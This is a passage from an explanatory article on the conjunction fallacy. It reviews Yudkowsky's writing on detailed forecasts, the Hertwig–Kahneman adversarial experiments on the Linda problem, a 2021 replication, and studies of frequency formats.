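If you ask only whether the woman is a bank teller, about 50 informed people say yes, all correctly, and about 100 guessers say yes, 10 of them correctly. A report of "bank teller" is therefore true in 60 cases out of 150, or 40%. If you ask about both facts, about 40 informed people correctly say that she is a feminist bank teller. Only 20 guessers say so, because they have to guess both facts, and between one and two of them are right. The longer report is therefore true about 69% of the time.

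None of this breaks the conjunction rule, which compares two statements on the same evidence. Here the longer report is extra evidence. After hearing it, you should give "bank teller" a probability of about 70%, still slightly above the 69% for the conjunction. This extra evidence could justify different estimates from groups who each hear one report, if they have some reason to think that a person is reporting what they know. It does much less to justify ranking the conjunction higher when someone sees both statements about Linda on one page, where nobody has claimed that either is true.

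Andreas Jarvstad and Ulrike Hahn tested this explanation in 2011. They found that people do infer a source's reliability from how likely its statements are, roughly as Bovens and Hartmann's model requires. But the model also implies that the error should be more common when the statements come from a reliable source, and that adding statements to the problem should change how often people make it, and they found neither effect.

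## The view in early writing on catastrophic risk: detail makes forecasts misleading

In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued that details should make readers trust a forecast less. Adding a detail can never raise a forecast's probability and usually lowers it, but experiments suggest that it often makes the forecast seem more probable. Details can make a report about the present more credible because they suggest that the speaker knows the facts, but forecasters can't know the future in the same way. Yudkowsky concluded that readers should discount vivid forecasts and accept a detail only if there is evidence for that specific detail.

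Yudkowsky applied the finding to global risks in a chapter of Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković's edited collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He also wrote three blog posts about it in September 2007, which are now on LessWrong. He had already shared the chapter's section on the conjunction fallacy, along with some passages he had cut, with the SL4 mailing list in *Re: Anti-singularity spam* (2006).

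### From experiments to futurists

The first post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, relies on three of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Yudkowsky uses the problem about Bill, the dull man who might be an accountant or play jazz, to show that even trained people make the error. Of 32 graduate students in decision science, 83% ranked "accountant who plays jazz" above "plays jazz". He uses the dice bet to show that the word "probable" isn't to blame, since participants only had to try to win $25. He also describes the professional forecasters who judged how likely a break in US-Soviet relations was. One group judged the break alone and another judged it following a Russian invasion of Poland, so nobody could have taken one statement to exclude the other. Of the three experiments, only this one involves the kind of prediction futurists make.

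*Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) turned the finding into advice. It begins with a 1981 experiment in which 68% of participants thought Ronald Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. Yudkowsky then asks what the forecasters in the Poland experiment could have done better. Knowing the conjunction rule wouldn't have been enough, because each of them saw only one statement and had nothing to compare it with.

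He answers in *Burdensome Details* that they should have been alarmed by the word "and", and should have cut their estimates by "a factor of four, at least". More generally, he wanted people to feel each added detail as a burden on the forecast.

Yudkowsky also asked readers to take forecasts apart and look for evidence for each piece. He once met someone captivated by a theory that universes replicate through black holes, that advanced civilizations manufacture these black holes, and that universes have evolved to make them do so. Evidence that universes replicate would support only one part of this theory, but a listener can easily treat it as support for the whole. If a futurist describes a nanotechnological war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms control agreement, Yudkowsky asks how the futurist knows it will be China.

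Psychologists were already familiar with the idea that a story should be judged no more probable than its weakest link. Baruch Fischhoff made this point in 1982, in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted but cut from his chapter. Fischhoff suggested that people may instead let the strong links make up for the weak ones. He thought lawyers exploited this by putting their weakest link near the start of a closing speech and finishing with claims nobody could dispute.

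### How large the discount should be

To explain how details add up, Yudkowsky proposes measuring the "absurdity" of a claim by the logarithm of its probability. A probability of 1/2 is one bit of absurdity, 1/4 is two bits and 1/16 is four. Suppose Reagan has a 1/16 chance of supporting unwed mothers (four bits) and a 1/2 chance of cutting support to local governments (one bit). Doing both then has five bits of absurdity, or a probability of 1/32 (about 3%). Someone who averages the bits instead of adding them gets 2.5 bits, or about 18%, which is nearly three times the probability that Reagan supports unwed mothers at all.

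The sum is correct only if the one bit measures how likely the cut is given that Reagan supports unwed mothers. Under Yudkowsky's post, a commenter, JoshSN, suggested that Reagan might support unwed mothers as part of a deal to get his spending cuts. If that were the only way it could happen, mentioning the cuts would add no absurdity. Another commenter, JDM, pointed out that the prediction with the cuts would then be as likely as the one without them, but still no more likely. So the right penalty for a detail depends on how likely the detail is given the rest of the story, and a fixed factor of four will often be wrong.

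Another problem with the factor of four is that Yudkowsky based it on the results of the Poland experiment, and a gap between two groups doesn't show which group was further from the truth. One commenter on *Conjunction Fallacy* said that, as one of the forecasters, they would feel "pretty helpless" even if they knew all about the bias, because they couldn't tell whether the estimate with the detail was too high or the estimate without it was too low.

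A second suggestion in Yudkowsky's post fits the latter case. He writes that the forecasters might have done better by thinking about why the two countries would suspend relations, since the simpler statement covers a suspension for any reason. This could raise the estimate for the simpler event, whereas the factor of four lowers the estimate for the detailed one. Either change could remove the gap, but they lead to quite different estimates of how likely a suspension was.

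Later summaries of the advice differ in strength. *[SEQ RERUN] Burdensome Details* reprints the forum wiki's summary, under which each additional detail must feel as though it drives the claim's probability "down towards zero". That is too strong for a detail that is almost certain given the rest of the story. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry, also called *Burdensome Details*, instead requires enough evidence to pin down each detail, and allows people to sum over the details they make no claim about. For example, someone who predicts a war without naming the country that starts it can add the chances for every country.

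### Alarming forecasts and reassuring ones

In the chapter, Yudkowsky also considered how people spend money on risks. He cites a 1993 experiment in which Eric Johnson and three colleagues asked business students about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. One group would pay an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the entire trip. The last policy covers everything the other two do, so it should be worth at least as much as either.

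Yudkowsky suggests that people might similarly pay more for diplomacy to prevent a nanotechnological attack by China than for a defense against such attacks from any source. The insurance experiment fits this claim better than the Linda problem does, because it measured what people would pay for protection. But travel insurance is very different from defense policy, and Yudkowsky says only that people "might" behave this way. He also mentions security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot" terrorism at the expense of emergency services that could help in any disaster.

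Yudkowsky's warning applies to reassuring stories too. He imagines someone who says there is no need to worry about a risk because of A, B, C, D and E, when the failure of any one could mean extinction. If each independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A reader impressed by the number of reasons could feel much safer than that.

The reasoning is different if any one of the five would be enough to prevent the disaster. If five independent safeguards each have a 50% chance of working, there is a 97% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.5⁵), and adding a sixth makes people safer. Before discounting a long list of reasons, readers need to know whether the conclusion depends on all of them or any one. Yudkowsky specifies that the conclusion in his example depends on all of them, but this is often less clear in real arguments.

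In the same 2006 message, Yudkowsky applied the finding to an optimistic forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in *The Singularity Is Near* that people would merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces and medical nanotechnology. Yudkowsky replied that smarter-than-human intelligence of some form is necessarily more probable than smarter-than-human intelligence that arises this way. His largest criticism of the book was that it contained "far, far too many details to be true".

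This objection was to Kurzweil's particular path to smarter-than-human intelligence, not to the outcome, which other paths could also reach. Yudkowsky said he found the predictions probable when stated vaguely, but Kurzweil's justifications improbable. He also conceded that he ought to choose a specific detail and argue that it was wrong, because otherwise one could make the same complaint about a detailed physics textbook. Such a textbook contains thousands of claims, but each has a great deal of evidence behind it. Readers can therefore count the details in a forecast to see where to look for errors, but they still need to check the evidence for each one.

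### Whether experiments had "nailed down" the explanation

The message about Kurzweil started an argument on the mailing list. Loosemore (2006), in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, objected that people would naturally take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she isn't active in the feminist movement. He also questioned whether futurists intend their predictions as strict conjunctions. They might be listing several factors that could contribute to an outcome, or giving partly independent arguments for it, in which case the conjunction rule wouldn't undermine their predictions.

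Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy*, answered that researchers had disconfirmed the first idea "a dozen ways from Tuesday", and told Loosemore to read the literature. Loosemore had meanwhile tried the dice bet himself and picked the losing sequence, because he noticed the proportion of greens but not that the first sequence was shorter. Yudkowsky pointed out that the resemblance theory predicts this mistake, which seems right. But he didn't address what futurists mean. He also dismissed the researchers Loosemore had cited, saying they belonged to a different field, after checking only two of the names. One of the others was Nick Chater, who later helped develop a theory of such errors.

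Yudkowsky gave his evidence the following year in *Conjunction Controversy (Or, How They Nail It Down)*. He wrote that researchers had "nearly absolutely nailed down" the conventional interpretation, that people judge probability by resemblance.

| Evidence in the post | What Yudkowsky takes it to show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups gave "feminist bank teller" an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4 (1 is most probable) | The "not a feminist" reading can't be the whole explanation | People may take "probable" to mean "plausible" |
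| Of 62 physicians, 60 said they had allowed for other symptoms | They didn't take a single symptom to exclude the rest | They answered this question after ranking the symptoms |
| Students matched statements about Borg to set-by-set results | People understood which results each statement covered | People may take "probable" to mean "plausible" |
| More than half chose the less probable option in bets on dice and on Linda | The word "probable" isn't the cause | People may misread what the bet pays for |
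| Ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at .99 | People substitute resemblance for probability | They may think that resemblance is what the question asks about |

Yudkowsky adds his own argument against the "not a feminist" reading. He says most bank tellers, even those who joined anti-nuclear demonstrations in college, are probably not active feminists, so people should still rank "bank teller" higher. That may well be true, but someone who disagrees has made a different guess about bank tellers and hasn't broken the conjunction rule.

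He calls the correlation "the ultimate proof", though he grants that it doesn't strictly prove substitution and challenges critics to explain it another way. But the correlation would also appear if people read "probable" as "plausible", a reading Hertwig and Gigerenzer had defended in 1999, so it doesn't show that people's answers are errors.

In a comment under the post, Yudkowsky argued that misreading the question wouldn't excuse people, because they misread real situations in the same way and "still lose the bet". This is a good reply for the people who lost money on the dice, but it is less convincing for the Linda problem, where people could take "probable" to mean "plausible" in conversation and still think about frequencies when they have something to lose.

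The post cites three works, all co-written by Kahneman. It discusses several alternative readings without naming the critics who proposed them, and it leaves out the experiments by Fiedler, by Dulany and Hilton, by Politzer and Noveck, and by Hertwig and Gigerenzer. It also omits two results from the 1983 paper it relies on. Violations fell when the health survey asked for counts, and they fell by less when the Linda problem used the "whether or not" wording. Yudkowsky did say that he was citing perhaps one in twenty of the experiments he had read about, and some of the evidence he left out would have supported his argument.

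When a reader brought up Gigerenzer's book *Gut Feelings*, Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, researchers widely considered Gigerenzer's criticisms refuted. The published record by 2007 was less one-sided. Mellers and colleagues, who included one researcher from each side, still disagreed after running experiments together in 2001. The economist Colin Camerer, quoted by Charness and colleagues, suggested in 1995 that some apparent biases might come from the wording or from conventions participants think the experimenter is following. Kahneman and Tversky had themselves listed conversational rules in 1982 among the things that complicate the study of errors in judgment.

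The post's main lesson is that readers who think of another explanation for an experiment should suspect that scientists have already tested it. Researchers had tested these explanations, but not all the results supported the standard interpretation. By 2007 they had good evidence that the error occurs in many settings and that the "not a feminist" reading can't account for all of it. They had not agreed on how often people misunderstand the question or why frequency formats help.

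Yudkowsky's explanation of the fallacy was also less settled than he suggested. In *Burdensome Details* he writes that the plausibility of one claim compensates for the implausibility of another, so that they "average out". This is closer to the averaging theory than to judgment by resemblance, although he presents it as part of the same explanation. The difference matters less for his advice to readers, since both theories allow an added detail to make a forecast seem more likely.

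### When a detail tells people something new

A detail can also make people better informed. Commenting on *Burdensome Details*, Nick Tarleton imagined that an invasion of Poland was the only reasonably likely event that could end diplomatic relations, and that no forecaster would think of it without a prompt. Those who read about the invasion would then have good reason to give a higher estimate than those who didn't. Loosemore had earlier made a similar point about an experiment with two groups of students. One group read about an earthquake in California causing a flood that kills more than 1,000 people, and thought this more likely than the other group thought such a flood anywhere in North America, from any cause. Loosemore suggested that the second group had never thought of earthquakes.

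Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose forecasters who see only "suspension of relations" think of minor disputes and give it 1%. Others read about an invasion, realize there is a 3% chance of one, and judge that it would lead to a suspension two times out of three, so they give the combination 2%. If then asked about a suspension for any reason, they would say 3%, so none of them has broken the conjunction rule. If they followed Yudkowsky's advice and divided their 2% by four, they would get 0.5%, a worse estimate.

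A commenter called g replied that Tversky and Kahneman had mentioned this mechanism themselves. In g's view, the forecasters would still be making a mistake, because at least one group must have estimated badly, but for a less embarrassing reason. Tarleton had already accepted that the forecasters would be guilty of "a massive failure of imagination". The distinction matters a good deal in practice, because readers should raise their estimate of the outcome if they have learned about a real danger, but lower it if a vivid story has misled them.

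Another commenter, Hastings, later gave a mathematical example. Statement A was that a certain very long number had a factor beginning with the digit 2, which would take years of computing time to check. Statement B gave a specific factor, which a computer could check in seconds. Someone who saw only A would have to allow that it might be false, but someone who also saw B could check it and be almost certain of both. Richard Kennaway replied that the result of the check is new information, and that given the same information, A is still at least as probable as A and B together. Both were right, because Hastings was comparing people with different information.

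The commenter Richard3 thought that most of futurists' detailed scenarios are meant to show that "something like this will happen". He compared them to *Frankenstein*, which has almost no chance of coming true as written but makes the danger of reckless experiments easy to understand. On this view, readers should ask how likely the general outcome is, and the probability of the exact story matters very little. He also saw a risk that some readers would mistake the invented details for the claim.

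### Attempts to dismiss the fallacy altogether

Another LessWrong member argued that the conjunction fallacy doesn't exist, because it appears only with statements and contexts that researchers have chosen to produce it. Others replied that nobody had claimed people make the error with every pair of statements. One of them accepted for the sake of argument that the researchers had communicated badly, but said that people meet equally misleading contexts in ordinary life. The same person described trusting plans more because they were detailed, then seeing them fail. Plans fail for many reasons, so this example can't show how often the detail is responsible.

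The most thorough challenge on the forum was *So You Think You're a Bayesian?* (2010), which argued that people are "natural frequentists" whose errors mostly disappear when a question is about frequencies. It used the Linda problem, the medical test, and Gigerenzer's work on overconfidence. When people answered general knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer, their average confidence was about 14 percentage points higher than the share they got right. When they instead estimated how many of 50 questions they had answered correctly, they slightly underestimated their score.

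A commenter called Unnamed pointed out that Kahneman, Tversky and others disputed this interpretation. The post's author then went through the papers on both sides. In one experiment, most people understood "and" as intended and still made the error, whether the question was about probabilities or frequencies. The author withdrew the claim, writing "We aren't natural frequentists", and concluded that when frequencies help, they seem to do so by making it easier to see that one group lies inside another. The author didn't think the issue was completely settled.

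## Do frequency questions remove the effect? The 2001 joint experiments and their replication

After the 1996 exchange, Kahneman and his critics still disagreed about whether asking for counts removes the conjunction effect when separate groups see one statement each. Kahneman and Tversky had found that Stanford students still gave much higher estimates for "bank tellers and active feminists" than for "bank tellers". Ralph Hertwig thought the word "and" might have caused the difference. He and Kahneman eventually ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers, a psychologist at Ohio State University, as arbiter.

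### Hertwig's Munich study

In an unpublished 1997 manuscript, Hertwig pointed out that Kahneman and Tversky had changed their wording when they switched to counts. They dropped the second "is" of the original statement, so readers could take "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean the union of the two groups, which includes everyone in either one.

To test this, he asked three groups of 30 students at the University of Munich about 1,000 women like Linda. Every group also estimated how many of the women were high school teachers.

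| What the group estimated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 132 | 95 |
| Bank tellers and active feminists | 337 | 250 |
| Bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement | 125 | 23 |

The effect came back when the question used "and" and disappeared when it used "who are". According to Mellers and colleagues, 30% of the students who got the "and" version spontaneously asked whether "and" meant people in both groups or in either. The experimenter told them to use whichever meaning seemed most appropriate.

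The means of 132 and 125 are weaker evidence than they look, because the estimates varied widely, with standard deviations of 149 and 171. The difference of 7 therefore has a standard error of about 41, and the study could easily have missed a true gap of 50 women. The medians are more convincing. The median estimate among students who read "who are" was about a quarter of the median among those who read only "bank tellers", so a few very high answers must have pulled the first group's mean up to 125.

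### What each side predicted

Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but he didn't believe the Stanford students had taken it to mean people in either group. He thought they had pictured a typical feminist bank teller and judged how well Linda fitted. He agreed with Hertwig that "who are" would produce no effect, because he thought the phrase was a strong hint that one group lies inside the other.

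Hertwig then suggested a third wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". It is clumsy, but it keeps the second verb from the original problem, so it is hard to read as a union. Hertwig predicted that the effect would vanish with this wording, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Kahneman also expected an effect with "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and" to misread.

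Mellers and colleagues called their method adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents design a test together and a neutral colleague acts as arbiter. Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Each opponent could add one experiment after seeing the first results, and each wrote his own interpretation. Mellers and colleagues recommended that the arbiter record everyone's predictions in advance, including how they would interpret results that went against them. They also recommended that the arbiter control the data and be free to publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. They presented the method as new, but an *Erratum* (2001) acknowledged that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988 to settle a dispute about goal-setting.

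### The three experiments

Participants read a sketch and answered a question such as "Of 100 people like Linda, how many are bank tellers?" Each participant saw only one of the tested descriptions per sketch. A second sketch described James, a rebellious college dropout from a bohemian family who had traveled to Asia to learn crafts. Its likely constituent was that James was an artist, and its unlikely one that he was a Republican.

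| Average estimate out of 100 | One filler (about 108 people per group) | No fillers (about 96 per group) | Five fillers (about 40 per group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linda:** feminists | 58.1 | 47.7 | 47.9 |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Conjunction with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Conjunction with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| **James:** artists | 41.0 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
| Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
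| Conjunction with "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| Conjunction with "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |

In the first experiment, people also estimated one filler item, "high school teachers" for Linda and "unemployed" for James. The Linda results favored Kahneman, since "and are" produced as large an effect as "and". "Feminist bank tellers" (32.3) also produced an effect, and so did "bank tellers who are feminists" (34.6), which neither man had expected. Only "feminists who are bank tellers" (27.6) produced no effect, although it describes the same women. Perhaps people who read it first thought of feminists and then considered how few work in banks. No wording produced an effect for James.

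Hertwig proposed running the second experiment without fillers, and this time his predictions were correct. The effect remained with "and" but disappeared with "and are" and "who are". The same happened with a version of the problem about Bill, the accountant. The James figures fit the union reading especially well, because the estimate for "Republicans and artists" was almost as high as the one for artists alone.

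Kahneman's experiment had five fillers, and participants ranked all the categories by frequency before estimating numbers. Both wordings now produced an effect for Linda and for James, with no reliable difference between "and" and "and are".

### Why the fillers mattered

In a between-subjects design, nobody sees both the conjunction and "bank tellers", so people don't need filler items to answer. But fillers give them something to compare the description with, and both men came to think that this comparison makes the effect more likely.

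Many participants gave two numbers that added up to 100, as if everyone like Linda had to be either a high school teacher or a bank teller, though the instructions didn't ask for this. About two thirds did so in the first joint experiment, compared with one third in Munich. In Munich, the effect appeared with both the "and" and "who are" wordings among students whose answers added up to 100, and with neither wording among the rest. This could explain why "who are" produced an effect in Ohio but not in Munich.

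Forcing the numbers to add up to 100 doesn't by itself make people give "feminist bank teller" a higher number than "bank teller", though. Suppose someone thinks that 20 of the women are teachers and five are bank tellers, four of whom are feminists. If they divide 100 between teachers and bank tellers in the same proportions, they get 80 and 20. Dividing it between teachers and feminist bank tellers gives about 83 and 17, so the conjunction still gets the lower number. To give it a higher one, people have to rate "feminist bank teller" higher relative to "teacher" than they rate "bank teller", as they would if they judged by fit.

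Whether people's answers add up to 100 also doesn't predict the effect equally well for every wording. In the first joint experiment, among people whose answers didn't add up to 100, the effect vanished with "and" and "who are" but remained with "and are", the wording Hertwig had chosen for its clarity. Neither man's theory predicts this. It might be chance, since only about a third of participants were in this group. People who choose to make their answers add up may also differ from the rest in other ways.

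The fillers may also explain why James showed no effect at first. People thought 55.3 out of 100 men like him were unemployed, more than they thought were artists. Mellers and colleagues suspected that such a strong filler brings the other estimates closer together. The gap between the likely and unlikely constituents was only 12.1 for James, compared with 33.5 for Linda, and a small gap leaves less room for a conjunction effect.

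### How Hertwig and Kahneman read the results

Hertwig noticed that the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3 between the second and third experiments, while the estimates for "and are" and for feminists hardly changed. The same happened with James. He concluded that researchers can make the effect appear or disappear by choosing particular fillers. But the third experiment also used different students, who first ranked the categories, so the fillers may not have caused the whole change.

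He also distrusted comparisons between groups in general. He cited the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, who had shown that one group can rate 9 as larger than another group rates 221. Presumably people think of 9 as large for a single digit and 221 as small for a three-digit number. The objection is weaker for counts out of 100, which mean the same thing to everyone, than for ratings of how large something seems.

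Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had "conclusively rejected" the idea that ambiguity explains the effect. The first experiment is good evidence against that idea in Linda's case, since people gave nearly identical estimates for "and" and "and are". The third had only about 40 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The result of the second experiment was "a complete surprise" to him. He suggested that people who see one item alone read its wording more closely and notice that "and are" restricts the group, while those who compare it with fillers picture a typical member. He admitted that he came up with this explanation after seeing the result, but he proposed ways to test it. If he was right, the effect with "and are" should return when people without fillers are distracted or in a good mood, and shrink when people with fillers read the items aloud.

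With this explanation, Kahneman conceded more to Hertwig than he seems to have recognized. If careful readers notice a restriction in "and are" but not in "and", then "and" must express it less clearly, which was Hertwig's original point. Kahneman denied that the union reading played any part in the second experiment because it had played none in the others, but people could read "and" differently when nothing else is on the page.

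In their joint conclusion, Hertwig accepted that ambiguity is only one factor in the conjunction effects that occur when questions ask for counts. Kahneman accepted that they had found conditions in which people override judgments of resemblance.

Even where the effect vanished, people weren't necessarily reasoning well. In the second experiment, the average estimates were 21.4 for bank tellers and 21.8 for bank tellers who "are feminists". Both figures can be about right only if practically every bank teller like Linda is a feminist, but a different group thought that fewer than half of all women like Linda were feminists. The estimate for the conjunction was probably still too high, though not high enough to produce a conjunction effect.

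### The 2021 replication

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the central comparison with 1,032 people recruited online in the United States. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Everyone read about both Linda and James and gave one estimate for each. They left out fillers so that people would have nothing to compare the descriptions with. The second joint experiment, where Hertwig's predictions had held, also had no fillers.

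| Average estimate out of 100 | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely constituent (feminists or artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely constituent (bank tellers or Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Conjunction with "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Conjunction with "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, the estimate for each conjunction was about twice the estimate for bank tellers. The effect size (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.49 for "and" (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.67) and 0.50 for "and are" (0.32 to 0.67). Psychologists usually call an effect of this size medium.

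For James, both conjunctions were slightly lower than "Republicans" (effect sizes −0.17 and −0.15), so there was no conjunction effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues call this a likely failed replication because the second and third joint experiments had found an effect for him with "and".

The two wordings made no difference for either person. The effect size for "and" compared with "and are" was −0.03 for Linda (−0.21 to 0.14) and −0.02 for James (−0.19 to 0.15). Chandrashekar and colleagues also ruled out a difference of 0.22, about the smallest that the second joint experiment had a reasonable chance of detecting. This is much better evidence of no difference than a nonsignificant result in a small study.

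They thought that the James results couldn't settle whether "and" is ambiguous, because there was no conjunction effect to explain. But the figures count against the union reading, in which people count everyone in either group, because the average for "Republicans and artists" was 15.2, far below the 36.2 for artists alone. In the second joint experiment that average was 42.7, the strongest sign of the union reading in the original data. If many people naturally read the phrase that way, a sample this large should have shown it.

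The replication supports Kahneman less clearly than the Linda results suggest. He had said that researchers should normally expect conjunction effects unless a strong cue makes people think about sets. The James question had no such cue, yet it showed no effect. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that James seemed less typical of an artist than Linda did of a feminist, and that Republicans seemed more common among people like James than bank tellers did among people like Linda. Earlier studies had found the error most often when one part of the conjunction is very unlikely and the other very likely. This difference between the sketches may well explain the James result, but Chandrashekar and colleagues compared them after seeing the results, and nobody had used this reasoning to predict that the James question would show no effect.

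The James results are also a problem for the averaging theory, because people gave lower estimates for the conjunctions than for either constituent. Averaging fits the Linda results well, since a weight of 0.8 on the unlikely part gives 19.6, the same as the estimate for "and are".

Participants also answered questions about the US population, and some of their answers suggest they weren't thinking about sets. Those asked about bank tellers estimated on average that 21.5% of women and 9.9% of men are bank tellers, but only 8.6% of all people. The figure for everyone has to lie between the figures for women and men, and the three questions appeared together. Either participants misunderstood the questions or they answered each one separately without noticing how the groups were related.

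### Whether people need counts or a visible group

The joint experiments tested people who saw only one statement. Researchers also disagreed about why counts help people who see both. According to the nested-sets hypothesis, which develops Tversky and Kahneman's idea about extensional cues, counts help only because they usually make it easy to see that one group lies inside another.

Some of the evidence comes from the medical problem about a rare disease. In 2003 Steven Sloman and colleagues rewrote the probability version so that it described a random sample of Americans taking the test. People then did about as well as they did with counts. In 2000 Jonathan Evans and colleagues kept the counts but gave the rate of false positives as one in 20 instead of 50 in 1,000. This made it harder to see how the groups fitted together, and fewer people found the answer. In 2003 Kimihiko Yamagishi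 found that counts helped only when people didn't have a diagram of the groups.

Sloman and colleagues also found that asking for counts gave no significant advantage in the Linda problem when seven filler items separated the conjunction from its constituents. If counts alone made people reason correctly, they should have helped there too.

Neace, Michaud and colleagues (2008), in *Frequency formats, probability formats, or problem structure?*, noticed that the frequency versions of the Linda problem in earlier studies usually told people to imagine a specific group, such as 100 women, but the probability versions usually didn't. They called this group a reference class. In their first experiment, they included the 100 women in every version. Of the students who estimated probabilities, 56% broke the conjunction rule, compared with 57% of those who estimated counts and 88% of those who ranked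 the statements by probability.

Their fourth experiment varied the reference class and the question separately, with 193 students in six groups.

| Share violating the rule | Ranked probabilities | Estimated probabilities | Estimated counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to imagine 100 women | 74% | 33% | 31% |
| No number of women given | 71% | 68% | 60% |

Mentioning 100 women halved the error whether people estimated probabilities or counts, and counts had no significant advantage in either row. The mention did not help people who ranked the statements. A fifth experiment used groups of 50, 100 and 279 women and again found almost the same overall error rate for counts (42%) and probabilities (41%), so the result did not depend on using exactly 100.

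One result fits this pattern less well. When students filled in their counts as "___ out of ___ are bank tellers", only 33% made the error, far fewer than with either kind of probability question. Neace and colleagues repeated this in a third experiment, where 36% made the error with the blanks and 56% with the ordinary count question. They argued that the blanks focus people on the group, but admitted they couldn't completely rule out a real advantage for counts.

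The wording of the questions is another possible reason. The ordinary count question in those experiments asked how many of 100 women the statement "Linda is a bank teller" applied to, which is a strange thing to ask about women other than Linda. The version with blanks referred to women who "are bank tellers". So did the count question in the fourth experiment, which had an error rate of 31% even though it had no blanks. The plural wording may therefore have helped as much as the blanks did.

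Students also explained how they had reached their answers. In the fourth experiment, about 71% of those who described judging by resemblance had made the error, compared with about 36% of those who mentioned the reference class. Students who estimated counts were less likely than the others to describe resemblance, but also less likely to mention the conjunction rule. Some explanations may not reflect how students originally answered. One student explained the rule correctly and added, "I didn't think of that earlier."

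These results conflict with Hertwig and Gigerenzer's Study 4, which tried to separate the same two factors. The error rate for counts without a stated number of women was 16% in Study 4 and 60% for Neace and colleagues. For probabilities with a stated number, it was 67% in Study 4 and 33% for Neace and colleagues.

Both experiments had only about 25 to 30 people in each group, but these gaps are probably too large to be due to chance. The wording might explain the second gap. Hertwig and Gigerenzer returned to Linda at the end, whereas Neace and colleagues asked about "a randomly chosen woman" from the 100, so people had no particular person to judge. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* describes a similar result, in which the share of people who chose the conjunction as more probable fell from 64% to 39% when the problem asked about a "selected Linda". The wording doesn't obviously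 explain the first gap, since both studies asked people to imagine women like Linda.

A defender of frequencies could also say that a question about a random woman from a group of 100 is already a question about frequencies, even if it contains the word "probability". On that view, Neace and colleagues showed only that people can think about frequencies without being asked for a count, not that frequencies are unnecessary. This makes the two theories hard to separate, and *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* notes that later exchanges found substantial overlap between them.

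### Which version of the frequency claim survives

The best-supported claim about frequency questions is that they reduce violations among people who see both statements, especially compared with ranking. Estimating a number accounts for some of this reduction, and picturing a definite group probably accounts for much of the rest. The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that counts eliminate the error in this design. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found no violations in one group of 20 students, but between 31% and 60% of the students whom Neace and colleagues asked for counts broke the rule.

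Little evidence supports the claim that asking for counts removes the effect when separate groups see one statement each. The best evidence was the second joint experiment, where the effect disappeared with "and are", but the much larger replication found a clear effect for Linda with the same wording and no fillers. The effect didn't appear for James in this design, but the count question can't explain that, because people answered the same kind of question about Linda. Someone who reads only the detailed description therefore can't rely on a frequency question to correct their estimate.

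## Does misreading explain the effect? Experiments that fix or check the meaning

Researchers can test in two ways whether people break the conjunction rule only because they misread the question. They can word a problem so that only one reading makes sense, or ask people afterwards what they took the words to mean. In the 2000s Daniel Osherson, Katya Tentori and Nicolao Bonini used both methods and concluded that the conjunction fallacy is a real error. Ralph Hertwig used similar methods and concluded that many apparent errors come from reasonable readings of "and". Their results conflict less than their conclusions, and much of the dispute is over whether people who answer an easier question than the one on the page have misunderstood it or made a mistake.

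### Bets on real events

Tversky and Kahneman's bet on Linda avoided the word "probable", but it was imaginary and nobody could settle it because Linda doesn't exist. In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues used bets on public events that hadn't happened yet. In one problem, described by Hertwig and colleagues, the first statement was that the share of adolescents in Texas who smoke would fall by at least 15% by September 1999. The second was that the Texas cigarette tax would rise by $1 a pack and the share would fall by that much. Participants marked either the statement that was "most likely to occur" or the one they "would like to bet on".

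People broke the conjunction rule as often when they bet as when they judged probability. If the cause had been that they took "probable" to mean "plausible", fewer of them should have broken it when they bet.

This is good evidence that the error can occur without a misreading of "probable", but it is weaker evidence about the Linda problem. Hertwig and Gigerenzer had argued that people adopt a nonmathematical sense of the word because the sketch of Linda would otherwise be irrelevant. The smoking problem has no sketch, so on their account people probably took "most likely" in the mathematical sense from the start, and betting had no misreading to correct. The word may matter more in the Linda problem, where even an imagined bet lowered the error rate. The chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* similarly reports that the error was less common in the betting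 studies than in the original problems, but that most participants still made it.

Asking people to bet on one of two statements does not rule out another misreading. They could take "smoking falls" to mean "smoking falls without a tax rise" and bet accordingly.

### Lists that include "A and not B"

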